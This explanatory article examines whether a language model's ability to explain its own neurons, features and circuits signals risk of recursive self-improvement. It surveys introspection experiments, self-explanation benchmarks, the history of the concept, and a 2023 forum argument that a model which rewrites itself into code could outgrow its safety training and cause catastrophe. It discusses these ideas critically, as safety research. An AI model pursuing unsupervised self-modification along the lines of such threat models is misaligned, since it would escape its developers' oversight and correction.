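# Whether a model's ability to interpret its own internals signals recursive self-improvement risk

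## What do "interpreting its own internals" and "recursive self-improvement" mean?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system improves itself in ways that make it better at producing further improvements. Some researchers argue that a model able to explain the parts that do its computing (its neurons, features and circuits) would be close to starting such a process, and that developers should treat the ability as a warning sign. Others reply that AI systems already speed up AI development without understanding their own workings, and that self-explanation is mainly a safety tool. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly the result of ambiguous terms. "Interpreting its own internals" covers at least three different activities, and "recursive self-improvement" has changed its meaning since the idea first appeared in the 1960s.

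### Weights, activations, features and circuits

A language model is a neural network that continues a text piece by piece. Suppose someone gives it the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it produces a second line ending in "rabbit". It does this through arithmetic on two sets of numbers, its weights and its activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same whatever text goes in. The activations are the numbers the network computes internally as it processes a particular text, so they change with the input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Nobody wrote a rule for rhyming, and nobody knows in advance which weights produce the rhyme.

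Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At each position in the text, the network keeps a long list of numbers, h, and every layer reads this list and adds to it. Some components, the attention heads, carry information from one position to another. Others, which contain the neurons, transform the information at a single position. A neuron's activation is σ(w·h + b), where w and b are weights and σ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero.

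A single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that stands for one concept. If φ is the direction for "rabbit" and h is the activation vector at some point in the text, then φ·h measures how strongly "rabbit" is present there. Barez and colleagues also require that pushing the activations along φ makes the model's output more rabbit-related. They treat straight-line directions as a useful approximation, since some concepts have a more complicated shape.

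Superposition is the storage of more features than there are neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts, rabbit, carrot and end-of-line, along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. When only "rabbit" is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The network can discard the negative readings and keep the correct one. When "rabbit" and "carrot" are both present, the activations sum to (0.5, 0.87) and each of the two reads at about 0.5, half its true strength. This method therefore works as long as few features are active at once, but the first neuron's activation depends on all three concepts. Real models have far more dimensions, so the directions can be nearly at right angles and interfere less. Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models, and Barez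 and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one identifiable computation. A hypothetical circuit for the couplet might include an attention head that brings the sound of "grab it" forward to the line break, a block of neurons there that turns the sound into the rabbit feature, and later components that steer the second line towards "rabbit". The circuits researchers have traced usually account for a single word of output, and may capture only some of the computation behind it.

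### Three kinds of self-interpretation

Self-interpretation means a model correctly explaining its own components or internal states, by any method. The method matters because it determines what information the model can access and what it could change.

**A model can report on its own state as it runs** by answering a question about what is going on inside it. Such reports are hard to verify because models are trained on a great deal of human writing about introspection and can imitate it. Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, addressed this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by planting the state to be reported. Lindsey recorded a model's activations on text that expressed a concept, subtracted its activations on a control text, and added the difference to its activations during an unrelated conversation. The model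 was then asked whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the internal state, so in the rabbit example, removing the rabbit direction must change the answer. The dependence must run inside the network, which rules out a model that infers its preoccupation by rereading text where it has already written "rabbit" three times. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it has a thought about rabbits, not just produce the word. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for this last condition, and further details in a model's report may be invented even where the detection is real.

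The wording of the prompt also matters. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected a concept into a model, removed it, and then asked the model whether an injection had occurred. The injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt explained how a model might access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by just 0.6 percentage points.

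Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model as a pair in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in the slot where a word would normally enter the network and writes a short description, z. The second, the reconstructor, receives only z and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², the squared distance between the real activation h and the reconstruction AR(z). The trained pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 means guessing the average activation every time and 1 means perfect recovery.

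Untrained copies produced nonsense because a model has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries that Claude had written of the text leading up to each activation. The training objective doesn't reward descriptions for being true, and they do contain false details, though they tend to get the theme right.

The carrot couplet comes from earlier work, in which Lindsey and other researchers found that Claude Haiku 3.5 was already considering rhymes such as "rabbit" by the end of the first line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the analysis on Claude Opus 4.6 with their own method. The descriptions of that model's activations at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse (and "habit" to "house", "carrots" to "cheese"), ran both versions through the reconstructor,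 and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The rhyme changed accordingly about half the time, which is reasonable evidence that the description had captured something the model was using. According to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the method is now common in developers' audits of models before release.

It is debatable whether this counts as the model interpreting itself. The verbalizer starts with the model's own weights, but further training changes them, and the original model never receives the description. The "self" would matter if the model had privileged access, meaning an advantage in explaining itself over another model given the same outside evidence. Barez and colleagues report that explainers built from a copy of the target usually outperform those built from a different model, which supports such an advantage.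 They also cite a study in which models predicted their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choice is, no better than they predicted other models'. They conclude that privileged access is possible on some tasks but far from reliable.

**An agent running interpretability tools on its own weights or a copy of them.** An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. To study the couplet, it would load a copy of its weights, run the line through it and record the activations. It might then apply a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that splits activations into many candidate features, only a few of which are active at a time. If it found a feature that seemed to represent "rabbit", it would suppress that feature and check whether the rhyme changed. Human researchers follow the same steps, and the agent doesn't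 need to introspect to carry them out.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came close to this when they gave their verbalizer to agents auditing a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents with the tool found the root cause of the misbehavior more often than agents without it. The target was another model, but an agent with access to its own weights could use the same procedure on them. It could also act on an explanation with a weight edit, which changes chosen weights directly, without further training. A model that only reports an injected thought has no such way to act on its report.

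### From Good's machine to automated AI research

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea of RSI its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses humans in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) traces the subject back to this passage and to the "intelligence explosion" that Good expected to follow. Good connected the project with understanding the human mind rather than the machine's, because he thought designers would need to know more about the human brain or human thought to build the first such machine.

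In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used "recursive self-improvement" much more narrowly, to mean a program rewriting the algorithm it thinks with. Suppose an AI stores its memories with algorithm X, and someone asks it for a better algorithm. The AI can install the result in itself and start its next job with a better memory, even though the request looks like an ordinary programming job.

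Self-modification alone does not produce a runaway process. Yudkowsky gave the example of a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, that searches for ways to speed up its own code until its time runs out. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, the extra speed lets it search a little more, and the total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, but never passes 25%. In general, if the first gain is g and each gain produces k times as much further gain, the total is g/(1 − k) when k is below 1 and grows without limit when k is 1 or more. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, could rewrite its own problem-solving rules and even the rules for rewriting rules, but it too ran out of improvements.

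Yudkowsky's picture suits a program whose source code contains its way of thinking. A modern language model's code is short and mostly describes how to multiply weights together, while its abilities are in the weights. To rewrite its own cognitive algorithm, such a model would have to find the weights responsible for an ability, understand them and change them, which is why self-interpretation came to seem relevant to RSI.

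The meaning of RSI has broadened. Companies now use the term for AI systems that do the work of human AI researchers, but they disagree on how much of that work the systems must do. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* reports that some count any contribution by AI to improving models, while others count only a fully autonomous process. On the looser definition, RSI has been happening for years, since developers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic now says that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development, under human supervision. Conitzer describes a working group that met in October 2026 to list the conditions under which RSI would be acceptable, and soon found that it had to define RSI, including whether a process counts if humans still perform some steps, or if they only supply hardware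 and approve proposals.

In 2025 some writers on AI safety objected that people were applying conclusions about Yudkowsky's kind of RSI to something quite different, and proposed separate terms for the two. In "introspective" self-improvement, the narrow sense, a system understands and directly changes its own workings. In "extrospective" improvement, the broad sense, more plainly called automated AI research, AI systems read papers, form hypotheses, write code, run experiments and analyse the data, as human researchers do. The model doing this research need not be the one being improved.

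The distinction matters for safety because automated AI research leaves code and experiment records that people can inspect, whereas introspective self-improvement could take place largely inside a model's activations. On the other hand, a system that understands how its own goals are stored might be able to preserve them through a change, while an automated researcher building a successor faces the same alignment problem as human developers. The two can overlap, since an agent that studies a copy of its own weights with standard tools is doing ordinary research on itself.

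### What "signals" could mean

Someone who says that self-interpretation signals RSI may mean that explaining its own parts well enough is sufficient for a model to improve itself and keep doing so. That the improvement would be rapid is a separate claim. To test sufficiency, researchers would let a model with good self-explanations edit a copy of its weights, then check whether the copy became more capable and, above all, better at the next round of edits. They would need to compare the results with those from the same effort spent on ordinary training, and from edits made without the explanations. If a model explained itself very well and still could not improve itself, that would count against the claim. This is conceivable because, as Barez and colleagues stress, identifying a mechanism and confirming its causal role does not automatically give control over the behaviour.

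The claim may instead be that self-interpretation is necessary, so that no system can improve itself much without it. For introspective self-improvement, this is true by definition. For automated AI research, it is an empirical claim. One clear case of a line of models each building a better successor, when no human or machine could explain their internals, would disprove it. The claim would gain support if progress stalled until an explanation of the network's internals got it moving again.

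Self-interpretation and self-improvement may instead be only correlated, because both need research skill. A model that is good at designing experiments, writing code and drawing conclusions will tend to be good both at interpretability and at making better models. If so, self-interpretation should stop predicting self-improvement once general research skill is held fixed. Researchers could check this by comparing models that score alike on ordinary research tasks but differ in how well they explain their own internals. A more direct experiment would give an agent correct explanations of its internals and measure the uplift, meaning how much better it does the same research with them than without them. If the two abilities are only correlated, the uplift should be small. Tests of privileged access are also relevant, because a model that explains other models as well as it explains itself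 is showing general interpretability skill.

How a warning system should use self-interpretation depends on which reading is correct. If self-interpretation is sufficient for recursive self-improvement, its appearance is a reason for alarm, but its absence isn't reassuring because there may be other routes. If it is only necessary, its absence is more informative, since recursive self-improvement can't happen without it. If it is a correlate, it can still be useful, provided that it appears early enough and is easier to measure than self-improvement itself. But the correlation can easily break, because training a verbalizer improves the model's explanations without necessarily making it a better researcher. Tests can also understate a model's ability to interpret itself. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to do introspective exercises, and that variants trained not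 to refuse did better.

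## Why would a model that understands its own parts be close to improving itself?

In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation for every neuron in the much smaller GPT-2. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict the neuron's activations, and OpenAI scored the explanation by the correlation between predicted and real activations. In *New OpenAI Paper*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, one reader extrapolated that GPT-6 would probably be able to analyse all of its own neurons with scores above 0.5, which seemed to the reader to be "recursive self-improvement territory".

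The reader didn't explain the connection, and someone else doubted that the task was possible, given superposition. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (OpenAI, 2023) raised the same problem: some neurons may mix many concepts, or stand for concepts that people have no words for, so no short description would fit them.

Even a model whose explanations reached a correlation of 0.5 for every neuron would know rather little about itself, because each explanation would account for about a quarter of the variation in a neuron's activations (0.5² = 0.25). A list of what each neuron responds to also leaves out how the neurons work together, and OpenAI named explaining whole circuits as a later goal. It would take further argument to show that a model able to describe its neurons is close to improving itself.

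### The argument step by step

A LessWrong post from the same month, *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* (2023), supplies one. "AGI" is artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The author had withdrawn an earlier version after a reader warned that it might give someone the idea of having an AI study itself. When OpenAI's paper came out, the author decided that the secret was no longer worth keeping, and published an expanded version. Its case for self-improvement comes down to four premises:

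1. A capable enough model can recover the algorithms that its weights carry out.
2. It can rewrite at least some of these algorithms as ordinary code, which will run efficiently on existing hardware.
3. Code is easier to reason about than weights, so the model can improve the code directly, without another long and expensive training run.
4. Each improvement leads to enough further improvement to keep the process going, and the ceiling is far above what training neural networks can reach.

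The fourth premise is the condition k > 1 from Yudkowsky's compiler example. If all four hold, the model needs only its weights, pen and paper to improve itself. A shortage of computing power or training data would no longer slow it down. It also would not have to build a successor that shares its goals, since it would be editing itself. The author adds that the model's abilities would outgrow whatever safety training it had received, leading to catastrophe.

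The author doesn't assume that a model must understand all of itself, since it could turn some parts into code and leave others as neural networks. The author's "shakiest hypothesis" is that this code would be efficient enough, which is uncertain because graphics processors already multiply matrices extremely well.

In the post's timeline, AI becomes better than humans in most domains before it becomes good at interpretability, and the research needed to understand its own workings might then take it a couple of years. A developer who relied on self-interpretation as a warning sign would therefore get the warning late, when the model was already powerful in other ways. The author also reasons that a model smart enough for good interpretability work is probably smart enough to convert itself into code, in which case the two abilities are only correlated.

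A later version of the argument drops the conversion to code. Lermen argued in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* (2025) that current AI systems have no special insight into their own workings. An automated researcher might notice that its working memory is too small for the job but not know how to enlarge it. Lermen still expected systems capable of the narrow kind of RSI to arrive eventually, for example after automated researchers discover designs that are easier to interpret.

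A reader of the essay then suggested that interpretability might speed this up, because AI is good at simple, repetitive tasks but poor at big conceptual breakthroughs, and interpretability offers plenty of repetitive work. For example, the reader wrote, someone could tell a sufficiently interpretable AI to look at millions of tiny circuits in its own network and adjust each one. Another commenter agreed and ranked a high-quality interpretability pipeline that AI systems can use on themselves among the most likely immediate causes of "game over".

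Many tiny improvements could add up to a large one. If each of a million adjustments removed one millionth of a model's remaining errors, and the gains didn't interfere with one another, errors would fall to (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 37% of their original level. But no ordinary test could detect an improvement of one part in a million, so the model couldn't check its adjustments one at a time. It would have to determine from its explanation of a circuit whether a change was an improvement, and explanations that account for only about a quarter of the variation would hardly be accurate enough for that.

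### A network that does addition on a circle

When commenters questioned whether a neural network could be turned into code, the author pointed to a small transformer whose algorithm people had worked out completely. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). For example, 100 + 50 = 150, and the remainder is 37. The network quickly memorised the 30% of possible pairs it saw during training, but it took about 10,000 passes through the data to learn to add the pairs it had not seen.

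The network adds by rotating. Imagine the hand of a clock with 113 marks on its face. For a chosen whole number k, the network turns the input a into the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113, and stores the angle as its cosine and sine. It does the same with b. It then combines the two angles with the identities taught in school:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

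The hand now points to the sum. Subtracting 113 is unnecessary because adding 113 to a number turns the hand through k full circles, back to where it was. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate c as cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct remainder.

With a single value of k, some wrong answers would score too close to the correct one. With k = 14, for example, the correct answer to 100 + 50 scores 1, and the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five values, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer gets 5 and 45 gets about 1.4, because a wrong answer that scores close to 1 for one value of k usually scores much lower for another.

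This account has passed stricter tests than most explanations of neural networks. Nanda and colleagues checked it by removing parts of the computation. When they deleted everything in the output except the five frequencies, the network's error measure fell by 70%, so the deleted parts had only been adding noise. When they instead removed the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the five sines and cosines, the network did worse than random guessing.

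The example does show that people can sometimes recover an algorithm from a network's weights and replace the network with much better code. Judging by its dimensions, this network has more than 200,000 weights. The code `(a + b) % 113` performs the same task exactly and far faster.

But the researchers could have written that line of code without looking inside the network, because they had chosen the task. Their analysis showed how the network adds, while writing the shortcut only requires knowing what it computes. Nobody has a one-line definition of writing a good poem or fixing a bug, so for abilities like these, the code would have to implement the algorithm recovered from the network. In the addition network, that would mean keeping the sines and cosines, which is tidier than the original weights but still a roundabout way to add.

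The explanation was also hard to extend, even to closely related tasks. The same kind of network can learn to multiply and take the remainder, but its method remained unclear until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026). Earlier analyses had looked for patterns suited to addition, which made the network appear to use every frequency at once. The network turns multiplication into addition of exponents, much as a slide rule does. With remainders after division by 7, for instance, 2 is the remainder of 3² and 6 is the remainder of 3³, so their product leaves the same remainder as 3⁵, which is 5. The clocks reappeared once researchers looked for patterns in the exponents. An AI that is good at mathematics might have found this sooner, but it would still have had to work out which mathematics fit this particular circuit.

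Even for addition, networks can learn different circuits. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a single abstract algorithm behind these networks, but it also describes how much their details vary. Simple networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are possible input numbers, while transformers used far fewer. Changing the training settings also changed the circuit.

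Most importantly, nothing in the example is recursive. A network that adds better is no better at finding the next improvement, so k is zero. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) comes a little closer, because it uses knowledge of the circuit to redesign the network. It restricts the geometry of the network's internal representations, or makes the network ignore the order of the two inputs, to try to skip the long memorisation phase. In this case, understanding a network helps people build one that learns better. But the improvement still works through training, which the 2023 argument was supposed to make unnecessary, and people came up with the redesign.

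### How much of a mind would fit into code?

The most detailed criticism of the 2023 post came from a commenter who had worked with neural networks for a couple of decades. The commenter agreed that networks do arithmetic wastefully but thought arithmetic was an extreme case. For planning, the commenter believed that people use something like tree search, exploring possible actions and then the actions that could follow each of those. The search procedure is easy to write as short code, but its power comes from a good sense of which branches are worth exploring, and that sense comes from large networks that have learned a vast number of associations. On this view, the networks are big because the problem is hard, and rewriting them as code would save little.

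In reply, the author compared training to evolution. Steel bones would be stronger than ours, but evolution never produced them because no series of small, useful changes leads from bone to steel. Training also works through small changes, so it may miss excellent algorithms that a designer could write down. The author challenged the commenter to name any non-trivial algorithm that works best inside a network.

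The comparison is a good reason to think that better algorithms could exist, but a much weaker reason to think that self-interpretation would find them. People didn't discover steel by examining bones. If training can't reach the best algorithms, those algorithms aren't in the weights, and a model could explain all its circuits without coming across them. It would have to invent them, which requires research ability more than self-knowledge. The author also conceded that no hand-coded program had come close even to GPT-2.

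The commenter also objected that a fixed algorithm can't keep improving with new data, as a network can. This doesn't matter for arithmetic, where there is nothing left to learn, but it matters a great deal for solving new problems. The author answered that the post was about algorithms that networks have already learned, and that better learning methods might exist too, since people designed the present ones. Both points are fair, but neither gives the model a way to keep learning after it has turned itself into code. It could keep most of its network and convert only the parts that no longer need to learn. The gain would be modest, because AI agents can already use a calculator program for arithmetic without knowing anything about their own circuits.

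The proposal to adjust millions of circuits avoids both objections because the model would still be a network. A commenter on Lermen's essay raised a different objection, that progress in AI had come from more computing power, human research and experiments, while making models transparent and modifying them directly had yielded little for the effort. The commenter asked why that should change.

One general reason to expect poor returns from an AI adjusting its own circuits by hand is that training already makes a huge number of tiny adjustments. At each step, a procedure called gradient descent works out which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, then moves all the weights slightly. The AI would be competing with gradient descent at what that procedure does best. Superposition makes the job harder, because changing a neuron to improve its contribution to one concept can spoil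 its contribution to others, and gradient descent takes these side effects into account automatically.

To help a model improve itself, understanding its own parts would have to work where gradient descent does badly. It might reveal two circuits that do the same job in different ways, or a useful circuit that is never active on the inputs where it would help. It might also help when nobody can write down a good measure of error for gradient descent to reduce. The poor results so far therefore weaken the argument but don't refute it. Results from letting models edit themselves are better evidence than general arguments on either side.

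### Can a network contain a model of itself?

Some readers thought the argument failed at its first premise. One commenter on *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* reasoned from superposition that a network would have to be bigger to hold a description of all its own features. Understanding that bigger network would then require a still bigger one, and so on. Another reader made the same point in *New OpenAI Paper*, saying that you need a larger model to interpret your model.

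The intuition rests partly on a comparison of sizes. A model with 100 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes. If it can read a million pieces of text at once, each drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, its input holds about two megabytes of information, one hundred-thousandth of the size of its weights. The model therefore can't read all its weights at once. It also couldn't memorise them, because a complete copy would fill all of its weights and leave no capacity for reading.

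This shows that a network can't hold all its own details in mind at once. It doesn't show that a system can't have full access to its own description. One reader in the thread gave the example of a quine, a program that prints its own source code. A quine may sound impossible, because the program would seem to need a copy of itself inside it, with another copy inside that. The trick is to use one piece of text twice, and it works in English too:

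Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction ends up with the instruction itself. The quoted half describes only the other half, so the regress never starts.

The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result in 1938. Let Q be any computable procedure that takes a program and an input. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that there is a program p that, given any input y, produces the same result as Q(p, y). So p behaves as if it had a copy of its own code. If Q finds the slowest step in a program, some program finds the slowest step in itself. Self-reference is therefore no obstacle to any analysis that a computer could carry out on another program.

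Kleene's theorem shows that a program can have access to its own code, not that it understands that code. A model that could print all 100 billion of its weights, as a quine prints its own source code, would not understand itself any better. The proof also assumes a computer with as much memory as it needs, which a network of fixed size doesn't have.

An agent, however, can use memory outside its network. It can keep a copy of its weights on disk, load one layer at a time and write its findings to a file. The copy doesn't change while the agent studies it, and the network never has to hold the whole copy at once.

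Whether this is enough depends on how well the problem can be split into smaller ones. One participant in the thread described breaking the network into pieces such as neurons or paths, analysing a few by hand, writing down the exact method, and having a model repeat it on the rest. If that produces too many results to read, the task of reading them can be split up in the same way. A larger network then has more pieces, but each piece is not necessarily harder to explain.

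The participant illustrated this with a network in which every neuron performs one simple operation on two neurons in the layer below. A neuron in layer 6 can then depend on up to 64 inputs, and one in layer 32 on more than four billion. The layer-32 neuron is hopelessly complicated to explain from scratch, but given an explanation of layer 31, it is just one simple operation on two neurons that are already understood.

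An opponent in the thread replied that a smarter mind uses more sophisticated methods, so analysing it takes more intelligence. The opponent had noticed that people who are weaker at debate often catch the separate statements in an argument but miss how they fit together. The participant answered that a patient teacher can break down the connections too. Someone who struggles with "if A then B" can learn it as "not A, or B", one piece at a time.

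The participant also had doubts about the procedure. Each piece might need its own kind of analysis, as multiplication did after addition, which would leave no general method to hand over. Or a few methods might cover everything, but applying them to every piece would produce a lot of data and nothing new. A complete set of small explanations may also be as long as the weights and no easier to use. Self-understanding would then fail if no explanation of the network were much shorter than the network, whatever its size. Commenters raised the same doubt about turning the network into code.

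Using a copy also makes it less clear what counts as "self". One commenter on *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* wondered whether an AI that couldn't see its own weights might train a "twin" on similar data and study that instead. Another replied that the twin would be a poor substitute because it would have different weights and perhaps different goals. The post's author meant any proposed ban on self-inspection to cover every copy.

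*Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety*, a post based on a 2023 talk, argues that advanced AI systems will do much of their thinking outside themselves and keep learning as they work. Understanding such a system would require a model of its surroundings and of how it learns, as well as of its internals. For example, an agent that keeps its plans in files can't find those plans by studying its weights.

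### What Rice's and Löb's theorems rule out

Some mathematical results limit what a program can determine about programs, including itself. According to Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

Suppose, for example, that a checker could always tell whether a program squares its input. For any other program, we could write a new one that first runs that program and then squares its own input. The new program squares its input only if the other program eventually stops. The checker would therefore reveal whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing had already shown that no procedure can do that.

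A self-improving AI would benefit from checking whether a rewritten version of itself always does what the old one did, or always does better. No method can answer such questions for all possible programs, but the AI doesn't need one, because it can reject any rewrite it is unable to analyse.

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a single pass through a transformer, which takes a fixed number of steps on text of limited length. In principle, someone could try every input. The addition network has 12,769 possible inputs, and Nanda and colleagues tested all those they hadn't used for training. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 could receive 10⁵⁰⁰ different texts just 100 pieces long. The number of inputs is therefore the practical limit for language models, and it applies to human developers as much as to an AI studying itself.

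Löb's theorem, from 1955, limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. If a system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", for any statement P, then it can prove P. Suppose P is "0 = 1". A system that could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable in this system, then 0 = 1 is true" could also prove that 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true.

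This is a problem for an AI that changes itself only when it can prove the change is good. Its improved version will also act on proofs, so the AI must trust those proofs before it approves the new version. If both versions use the same formal system, the AI must therefore trust its own system. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this failure of trust the Löbian obstacle. "Tiling" refers to an agent that builds a similar or better version of itself, which then builds another, like tiles repeating across a floor.

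In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) take up an earlier observation that the obstacle disappears for agents that reason with probabilities, because such an agent needs only to expect that its successor will do well. They prove, for instance, that an agent that chooses its whole plan in advance to get the best expected result never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself. The proof assumes that results depend only on how the agent behaves, not on how it thinks.

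Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because an agent that settles everything in advance never has to trust a later version of itself. A realistic theory would have to let an agent trust a successor whose decisions it can't predict, since it usually won't be able to predict those of an improved successor. Their results also concern whether an agent would keep its present character, not how it could become more capable. Language models don't act only on proofs, so Löb's theorem does little to prevent them from improving themselves. But it does mean a model couldn't prove its own reliability by reasoning harder within the same system.

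Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a self-improving program that does require proof. One part of the program works on its task and another searches for proofs. The program starts with axioms describing its hardware, what is known about its environment, the rewards it is meant to collect and its own complete code. It can contain this self-description without circularity, as a quine does.

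The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's code, together with a proof that making the change now will bring more expected reward than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code alone would mean continuing to search, so the proof has to show that this rewrite is better than waiting for another one. Schmidhuber concludes that every change the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms and resources.

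A Gödel machine starts with a complete description of its own code, which is far more than interpretability offers for any large neural network. It may still never improve, because it has to ignore every rewrite it can't prove useful, and a proof may take too long or be impossible from its axioms. Schmidhuber plays down this limit by arguing that humans can't do much without a proof either, but AI developers routinely change their systems without one, by trying changes and measuring the results. A model editing its own weights could do the same.

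## How well can models explain their own parts today?

In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2 and scored each explanation. GPT-4 read passages labeled with a neuron's activation on each word and wrote an explanation of the neuron. It then simulated the neuron by using only that explanation to predict the activation on each word. The explanation score is the correlation between the simulated and real activations, and later work still uses versions of it.

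Suppose GPT-4 explains a neuron as "responds to rabbits", and the text is "She feeds rabbits lettuce". The real activations on the four words are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the simulated ones are 0, 1, 9 and 0. The explanation score is the correlation between the two lists, which both average 2.5. Subtracting 2.5 from every number, multiplying the results in pairs and adding the products gives 47. The sums of the squared differences from the average are 43 and 57, so dividing 47 by √(43 × 57), or about 49.5, gives a score of 0.95. The score is high because the simulated activations also peak on "rabbits", although the explanation leaves out whatever makes the neuron respond to "lettuce".

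OpenAI scored GPT-4's explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Over 1,000, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Scores rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its explanations. More capable models also explained neurons better on average, but GPT-4 still did worse than people. The method worked less well on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

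Even a high score doesn't show what a neuron does in the network. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help the network count sentences, and "responds to full stops" fits both. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations more strictly. A neuron had to activate on all the text that fitted its explanation and on nothing else, so "responds to rabbits" would fail if the neuron ignored "bunny" or reacted to hamsters. The researchers also intervened on neurons to check whether they carried the concept in the model's computation. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

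GPT-4 was explaining a smaller, older model from a list of words and numbers, so none of this was self-interpretation. Even with the same kind of list for its own neurons, it would have been in the same position as any outside reader.

### Training a model to explain itself

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave the explainer more direct access. They inserted a direction from the target model's activations into the explainer where a word would normally go, and trained the explainer to describe it. The explainer was sometimes a copy of the target and sometimes a different model, which allowed a direct test of privileged access.

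The main task was to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Sparse autoencoders had already split its activations into about 131,000 features per layer, and a public database, Neuronpedia, supplied a written label for each one. The explainer learned to produce each feature's label from its direction alone. Li and colleagues then tested it on 1,550 features held out of training and on whole activations, which mix many features.

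In another task, the explainer predicts the result of an experiment on the network. For example, the target reads "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the answer changes from "France" and, if so, to what. In the third task, the target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainer predicts how the answer would change without the hint.

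The table shows how well different models described the features and activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The middle column gives a language model's rating, out of 100, of how closely the descriptions matched the Neuronpedia labels. The last column gives the explanation score on whole activations.

| Explainer | Match with labels | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76 | 0.50 |
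| Llama-3-8B (the previous version) | 77 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (the version trained to follow instructions) | 77 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, activations aligned beforehand | 74 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | 64 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B (another developer's model) | 70 | 0.21 |
| Label of the most similar known feature | 59 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of five attempts | 40 | 0.43 |

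The target model described itself much better than Qwen3-8B or a model with almost nine times as many weights did. It also needed fewer examples. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached between 71% and 89% of its final performance, depending on the measure, while Qwen3-8B reached between 24% and 66% of its own final performance, which was lower.

For the other two tasks, Li and colleagues also used Qwen3-8B as the target. After training, it predicted the exact result of swapping its own activations 64% of the time, compared with 54% for Llama-3.1-8B. On the hint task, the gap was wider, 83% to 58%.

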